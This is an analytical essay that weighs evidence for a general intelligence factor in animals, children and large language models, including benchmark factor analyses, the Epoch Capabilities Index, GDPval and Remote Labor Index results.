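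The results for primates are less consistent. Among 53 rhesus macaques, one component accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in scores on six tasks. But the researchers were studying mental decline in old age, and monkeys that had declined in everything may have produced some of this shared variance. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) also reported evidence of a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of several primate species, found that a single factor was not enough to account for the differences between individual chimpanzees.

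In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) extend the search for a common factor to pigeons, which are often given tasks similar to those used with humans and other primates. Researchers have also found a common factor in dogs, but *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests link it to general intelligence.

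In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for pupils, this means that if one animal beats another on one test, it also does better on a second about 56 per cent of the time. At the human average correlation of about 0.30, the figure is 60 per cent. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

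Measurement error probably lowers the correlations between animals' test scores, because an animal's score can depend on whether it is tired, frightened or hungry enough to work for food. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.185 between their scores would correspond to a correlation of 0.37 between the abilities they measure. Researchers have measured reliability in too few species to know how large the correction should be.

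### Differences across species

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined decades of experiments on 24 primate genera, or groups of closely related species. The experiments used 30 procedures of nine general kinds. In one procedure, an animal had to get a piece of food off a bent wire. In another, it watched an experimenter hide food in one container from each of eight pairs, then had to remember which containers held the food. Two chimpanzees chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and two macaques 61 per cent.

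Deaner and colleagues modelled the performance of genus *i* in procedure *j* as

Z*ᵢⱼ* = θ*ᵢ* + η*ᵢ*,*g*(*j*) + ε*ᵢⱼ*

where θ*ᵢ* is the genus's general score, η is its particular strength or weakness at the kind of task to which the procedure belongs, and ε is error. If primates were mostly specialists, η would be large. None of the estimates of η differed reliably from zero, and leaving η out of the model made its predictions no worse. With or without it, the model correctly predicted which genus did better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85 per cent. The great apes (here chimpanzees and bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) came out ahead of every other group.

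The 85 per cent figure overstates how well the model predicts, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the general scores from the same comparisons they then predicted. Many of the experiments also tested only a few animals. In one, macaques did better than all three kinds of great ape, perhaps because the objects were in clear plastic bins, which researchers later found to be highly distracting for some species. Such a bias matters less when the same genera do best across many different tasks. But the data included no social tasks and no humans.

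Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) used records of behaviour instead of test scores. They searched about 4,000 papers for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. When they analysed these measures together with group size and two features of diet, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance.

A few unusual genera may strongly influence such results. In an earlier survey by Reader and Laland, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys accounted for 96 per cent of recorded cases of tool use, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*. These genera still stood out after the researchers allowed for how much each had been studied.

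Even a strong *G* doesn't show that species differ in one underlying ability, because several separate abilities could have evolved together, as Deaner and colleagues point out. They also reject the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. Burkart and colleagues think the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine evolved specialisations with skills that individuals learn. Natural selection can give a species an excellent memory for where it stored food without making it better at anything else, which would explain the squirrel in Kevin Kelly's example.

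Critics disagree about how much of the mixture is general. One commentary on the review by Burkart and colleagues is titled "G but not g", and other critics doubt that even *G* is a single thing. *A Modular Mind?* used data from individual animals of seven primate species. Overall differences between the species accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in performance, and differences in which kinds of task each species did well accounted for another 17 per cent.

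The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* reports a broader criticism, that researchers overvalue human-like abilities and assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people. The problem of who chooses the skills is especially acute when comparing species, since a list based on what bats do well would probably include catching moths in the dark.

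### One test battery for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were physical, involving space, quantities and causes. The other six were social, involving learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

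| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a hidden reward as containers change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after seeing the solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
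| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, and that their results do not support the general-intelligence account.

The children did significantly better on nine tasks and the chimpanzees on three, with no significant difference on the other four, so neither group did better on every task. The tie on the physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which had only one trial. Without it, the same method of averaging would put the children ahead by about 73 to 67 per cent. Three problems about learning from a demonstration make up a third of the social score. Without them, the children's social lead would shrink from 38 percentage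 points to about 20, still much larger than their lead on the physical tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of tests could have given different results. They also suggest that humans may instead be special in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on the causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool.

Because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were still years away from school, a tie between them suggests only that people don't start life with an advantage in everything. Human adults plainly reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees do.

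Later researchers gave the battery to other animals, and the results make it hard to rank the species from least to most intelligent. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, which tested baboons and macaques, suggests that apes may differ from monkeys in particular domains instead of in general intelligence. In *The lemur baseline*, three species of lemur did worse than apes on the spatial tasks but about as well on the social ones. Great apes have brains more than 200 times as large as a mouse lemur's, yet on the tasks about other minds they did worse than every other species except mouse lemurs. It seems more likely that these tasks also measure something else, such as readiness to respond to a human face, than that ring-tailed lemurs understand other minds better than chimpanzees do.

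*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform much like great apes on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred dogs to live in human society. Comparing dogs with chimpanzees is therefore much like comparing the composer with the novelist.

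### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Chimpanzees may even outperform human adults at a mental skill. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported experiments with a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen, and after a fraction of a second white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Someone guessing at random would get all five right once in 120 attempts.

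When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people who practised the task matched his accuracy at the shortest exposure, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found in 2010 that practised people could do at least as well. These studies were very small, as was the original, whose famous result came from one exceptional chimpanzee. They can't show which species has the better memory on average, but they do remove the evidence that chimpanzees have a capacity humans can't match.

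The precedent would hold even if Ayumu had kept his lead, because human adults would still have been ahead at arithmetic, planning, medicine and thousands of other things. The chimpanzee would have been much like the composer in the supplement's example, who is ahead at one skill and behind at two thousand.

### Brains or societies?

Culture is a much more serious problem for the precedent. The moon landing took a huge workforce using mathematics, metallurgy and engineering that earlier generations had worked out. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (Claidière, Smith and colleagues, 2014) traces the success of the human species to culture, and notes that innovations often don't gradually accumulate in the cultures of other animals. Herrmann and colleagues go further, and expect a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few distinctively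 human cognitive skills.

If so, Yudkowsky and Soares are comparing societies and their histories as well as brains. People with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal, so most of the difference between their achievements and a moon landing has little to do with individual intelligence. It might be fairer to compare one chimpanzee with one person who had never learned anything from anyone, and it isn't obvious that the person would do far better.

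The natural reply is that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Chimpanzees who live among people pick up very little human culture. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home as if she were their child. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. Part of her failure is explained by a chimpanzee's vocal tract, which is poorly suited to speech. Later chimpanzees learned many more signs, but none learned to read novels or do algebra. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had also grown up in close contact with people, yet the chimpanzees solved only 10 per cent of the problems after seeing a demonstration, compared with 86 per cent for the toddlers.

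The capacity comes in degrees. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026) reports wide agreement that many primates have some form of culture, even though human culture is distinctive. In the experiment by Claidière and colleagues, baboons reproduced patterns on a touchscreen, and each baboon's attempt became the pattern for the next baboon. Systematic structure emerged over a chain of these attempts, as it does in similar experiments with people.

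Culture may also have made brains more capable. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes the hypothesis that when animals benefit from learning from one another, natural selection favours brains that are better at it, which leads to more reliance on culture. Burkart and colleagues add that learning from others nearly always involves practising alone, so selection for one kind of learning should improve the other.

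*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on two closely related species in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones, even though both lived under similar conditions. That fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the species could also explain the result. For example, the Sumatran orangutans were more cautious and less rough with objects, which may have helped.

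The reply shows that culture doesn't replace a cognitive explanation of the human lead, but it also means that the size of the lead is a poor guide to how much brains differ. A small difference in ability can separate a species with moon rockets from one without them if it determines whether a species keeps slightly more of each generation's discoveries than it loses. The human lead might then be broad because people have a few skills for learning from others, not because they have more of every ability.

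Chimpanzees in many places depend on human decisions about forests and hunting, whether humans owe their lead to better brains or to recorded knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore use the case of humans and chimpanzees to show that one side may have an overwhelming advantage even though no single scale ranks the two.

It gives less support to the idea that one machine could do the same to humanity. A superintelligence in their sense would have to outdo groups of people as well as individuals. Human groups already accumulate knowledge, while groups of chimpanzees accumulate very little, so having a culture to draw on wouldn't by itself give a machine a comparable lead. The machine would have to learn, share or build on knowledge much better than human societies do.

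## Whether abilities rise and fall together in AI systems

Researchers have borrowed the psychologists' method to find out whether skills overlap in machines, using AI models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models) in place of tests. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. If premise 2 holds among these models, one that beats another at law should usually beat it at algebra too.

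In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used scores that they had downloaded from a public website in March 2024. Many of the 3,862 models there were slight variations of one another, so they cut the list to 591 reasonably distinct ones, each with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for pupils, one model would lead on both of two tests in about 76 per cent of pairs. (This is rough, because the scores don't follow bell curves closely.)

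Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation in people at 0.45 to 0.50. That is higher than Plomin and Deary's 0.30, which covers more diverse abilities, but well below the 0.73 average for AI models. Part of the gap comes from more accurate measurement, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the models' average was only 0.63. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor, as in people, but the data supported only one, which combined reading with knowledge of particular subjects.

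Later studies found that the first dimension accounted for even more of the variation in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard. It had 96 complete entries, some of which were the same model at different settings. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) applies the method to creative tasks in six domains.

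| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some are for components, which include variance specific to single tests, but all are above the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people. The creative result is the most relevant to the composer and his sister. Its single dimension still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance after the researchers removed differences in fluid reasoning. If composing and novel-writing behave like those six domains, pairs like the siblings are rarer among language models than among people.

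### Tests that resemble one another

A general factor means less when the tests are very similar. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores on European and American history correlated at 0.97. None of the 12 tests required reasoning about shapes or space. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the general factor, but note that even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

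But similar content can't be the whole explanation. The weakest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, while European history correlated at 0.80 with a mixture of algebra, statistics and econometrics.

Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the general factor they found as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. They gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use with people. One was a set of visual matrices, where the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. Such reasoning tests are among the best indicators of *g* in people, but the models' scores on the matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks.

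With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this apparent difference between people and machines may not be real. The models also had trouble with images in general, so the visual matrices may have measured their ability to interpret images as much as their reasoning. The combined score on all three neuropsychological tests, including plain-text versions, correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

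### Pooling old and new models

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose that eight invented models take a law exam and a coding test:

| Model | Generation | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 20 | 20 |
| B | Old | 20 | 30 |
| C | Old | 30 | 20 |
| D | Old | 30 | 30 |
| E | New | 70 | 70 |
| F | New | 70 | 80 |
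| G | New | 80 | 70 |
| H | New | 80 | 80 |

Within each generation, the correlation between models' law and coding scores is 0. Across all eight models it is 0.96, because every new model beats every old one at both. The first principal component accounts for 50 per cent of the variance within each generation and 98 per cent when the generations are pooled.

A much smaller gap could still produce a misleading correlation. If two equally large generations differ by *d* standard deviations on both tests, and the tests are unrelated within each generation, the pooled correlation is *d*²/(4 + *d*²). A gap of two standard deviations gives 0.5. Psychologists face the same problem with children. Vocabulary correlates with shoe size in a group that mixes six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, so psychologists compare children of the same age. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress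 in AI, gives the same warning about benchmarks, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The pooled correlation is real, and anyone who replaces model A with model E will get better legal answers and better code. But the table can't show that the same thing improved both the law and coding scores. The developers might have hired lawyers to write legal training material and programmers to write coding material.

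Researchers can partly correct for pooling by estimating how each score rises with release date and analysing what remains. When Krakauer did this for his 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This 15-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per setting, the drop was 24 points.

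These adjustments may not remove the whole effect, because both researchers fitted straight lines. If scores jumped with a particular generation, a straight line would leave some of the jump in the data. Still, the evidence so far suggests that abilities overlap considerably even among language models of about the same age.

Age is a less likely explanation for the correlations in Ilić and Gignac's study, because half of the models in their larger sample had joined the website within about the previous five months. But those models varied widely in size, and some had around a thousand times as many *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) as others. The number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54.

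In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor in such studies largely reflects model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns regards the influence of size as a flaw in the usual method because he wants to measure what models can do, not how large they are.

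This is hardly a flaw for premise 2. If enlarging a model improves its performance in law, algebra and reading, those abilities overlap because they have a common cause. Size would also be a better-identified cause than any psychologists have found for *g* in people. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Google researchers varied the size of the language model PaLM 2 from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters and tested the versions on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not in a straight line on every test. Because the researchers changed the size themselves, this is stronger evidence of a common cause than any correlation between finished models.

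### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor among AI models has already peaked. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using benchmarks for general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
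| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training ever larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. Some of the newest models, for example, work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The figure of 64 per cent is almost no evidence that the models' abilities rise and fall together. With only four models, chance correlations are so large that four unrelated tests would, on average, give a first component that explains roughly 60 per cent of the variance. Krakauer presents the result as descriptive because four models are too few for a significance test.

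He is more confident in a fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods, which he found using five benchmarks and seven models in each period. He interprets the fall as real divergence in how developers build models. But with only seven models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Correlations also shrink when the best models all approach full marks, because the remaining differences are small and largely noise.

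The results also depend on which benchmarks are used. Krakauer's abstract reports that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive. One passage in the paper attributes the 28 correlations to a set of six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and the five core benchmarks form ten. The set of six includes a harder test of general knowledge, which correlated with coding at only 0.04. On that set, with just nine models, the first component explains about 62 per cent of the variance.

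Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. He infers that models improve in some abilities at the expense of others, but removing the component would produce about this average even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another, and with five tests this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

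The exceptions were competition mathematics and advanced science questions, which still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and coding, which still correlated at 0.53. These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities below the general factor, like those below *g* in people, though this too is based on only 19 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

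1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 per cent where capability equals difficulty. For example, if an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 95 and 50 per cent, so the hard benchmark separates the two models much better.

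A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Two models' capabilities can therefore be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link those benchmarks. These links matter because developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark once new models get nearly everything right. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a capability value.

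The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A score means nothing by itself, but gaps between models can be compared with the 20 points between those two. Scores can shift a little as new results arrive, and the set of benchmarks keeps growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more were added around the start of July.

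The method gives every model a single capability value however its benchmark scores are related, so rising values are not evidence for premise 2. How closely the index fits those scores is better evidence. Its correlations with individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, although Epoch AI notes that some correlation is inevitable because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

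Correlations between pairs of benchmarks avoid that problem. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. One would expect the opposite, so the two figures may have been swapped, but even the lower one is high. These correlations can still be affected by the pooling problem, because they depend on which models were tested on each benchmark.

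Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to claims of this kind because such a scale may be only ordinal, in which case it can't show whether progress is speeding up. The objection has force because the equal steps depend on the shape of the curve the method assumes. It doesn't affect Premise 4, since comparing two minds requires only their order.

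A single score can also hide large differences between a model's abilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model might have a general score of 155 but do as well in mathematics as a typical model with a score of 160.

### One ability or many separate investments

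Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. In a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights for all the main benchmarks. This share is lower than in the other studies, probably in part because the benchmarks were more varied. Many scores were also missing, so the analysis estimated them from similar models.

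The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component seems to reflect what one company chose to work on.

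Zhu found further, though limited, evidence that a single score does not fully capture a model's abilities. He predicted models' scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The improvement was small, and it reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The work-related benchmarks also did not form a separate factor under the rule he had fixed in advance.

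Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve each one.

Other industry practices could make models look more general than they are. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers know the benchmarks and try to score well on them. A company that collects more of the web gets more text about both history and medicine, so its model could improve at both even if learning one doesn't help with the other. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning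 mastery of material the models have already practised.

The distinction matters for Davis's objection to Bostrom because progress in programming would improve other abilities by itself only in the deep world. In the contingent world, someone, possibly the system itself, would have to work on each ability separately. Breadth could still keep growing, but only as long as that work continued.

There is evidence for both worlds. Kearns recounts how researchers found that training larger models on internet text seemed to improve translation, summarising and many other language tasks. That favours the deep world, because predicting the next word isn't practice at any one of these tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the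 large sums developers spend on specialised training material, which would be less necessary if everything improved together. But developers might buy this material even in the deep world, if practice in one field also helped in others.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

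### Machines that don't share a design

All of these studies compare only language models. According to Kearns, nearly all language models today use the same neural network design, the Transformer. So the studies can't show that abilities rise and fall together in every kind of AI system.

A 2023 LessWrong reply to Scott Alexander's essay objects that people have a general factor largely because their brains share an architecture, whereas AI systems can have very different ones. GPT-4 would probably do well on a written exam about football but couldn't take part in a practical one, while a trained monkey could manage only the practical. The reply concludes that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but that whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car isn't a good question.

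Across machines in general, abilities need not rise and fall together. If a chess program, a Go program, a self-driving car and a speech recogniser each score 1 on their own task and 0 on the other three, then scores on any two of the tasks correlate at −⅓. The tables of scores used to find the general factor contain no such specialists, because a system must be able to attempt most of the benchmarks to be included.

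A commenter on the reply suggested that computation and data might play roughly the same role in AI systems that *g* plays in people. He thought that most of the progress of the past twenty years came from increases in both, and that more of either tends to help a system with whatever it is learning. He also thought that the objection was losing force by 2023, because single large models were replacing collections of specialised parts. The PaLM 2 experiment and the correlation between size and general ability both fit his suggestion.

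Extra computation broadens a system's abilities only if the system is learning something broad. Stockfish plays better chess when given more time to search, but it still can't read a contract. Language models improve in many subjects at once because they learn from text about nearly everything.

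## How wide the range is on which AI systems match or exceed people

One language model can beat another in nearly every subject while both do worse than people in most of them. Testing Premise 6 therefore requires comparing AI systems with people on tasks that matter in practice. In the most useful tests, experts judge whether an AI system's work or a professional's is better.

### Professional tasks

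The broadest of these tests is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. From each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, or four in retail. A language model classified the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and private detectives, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

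Choosing occupations by pay excludes activities like party games. But each chosen occupation supplies the same number of tasks regardless of pay, so concierges count as much as software developers.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. The published comparisons use 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI products, which took over an hour per comparison. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because the models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

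| Model | Results published | Work rated as good as or better than the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The GPT-4o figure is from Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*, and the 2026 figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. The original paper says in one sentence that the best result was "just over half the tasks", but the figure it reports is 47.6 per cent, just under half.

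These percentages include ties, so two equally good experts who sometimes tied would each score above 50 per cent. If they tied on a tenth of the tasks, each would win or tie on 55 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4 per cent of its comparisons, so it was still behind the experts. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 per cent, so it won more often than it lost unless at least about 70 per cent of its comparisons were ties.

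How far ahead it is remains unclear, partly because experts often disagree about which product is better. In the original study, two graders agreed 71 per cent of the time. For simplicity, suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the truly better product with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. Even a model that was better on every task would then win only about 82 per cent of the gradings. Graders probably agree more often when one product is much better, so the real limit may be higher, but scores in the eighties still make it hard to tell a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

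OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its own adaptation of GDPval and placed Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. That means Astra's work would win about 44 per cent of the time against Sol's. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it put in less effort. On a test of business workflows, Astra led by 69 per cent to 60. Neither model did better on both tests, even though Astra is newer and both come from OpenAI.

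### Whole freelance projects

GPT-5.5 does far worse on complete freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on work that freelancers had already been paid to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the sample has 240 projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 of the site's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

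For each project, three trained evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six out of 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which comes to 38 projects. (A slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent, comes from before evaluators had finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that they had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.)

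The same model matched or beat professionals on 85 per cent of tasks in one test and about 6 per cent in the other. Both tests measure whether the AI system's work is at least as good as a professional's, so a stricter standard probably isn't the main reason for the gap. But the work differs, since GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound. One freelance client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

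The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent reflects changes in the test conditions as well as better models. The early systems had a budget of $30 per project. The later ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. The choice of judge also affects the results. An AI judge that can't operate the design software will miss flaws such as the malformed bathroom. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25 per cent.

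Neither test measures whether a machine could do a whole job, which for a lawyer includes finding out what a client wants before anyone can write the brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

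### Ten human abilities

Researchers can also measure breadth with psychologists' list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adapted tests of each for machines, and weighted them equally. A system that matched the educated adult on all ten would score 100 per cent.

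| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
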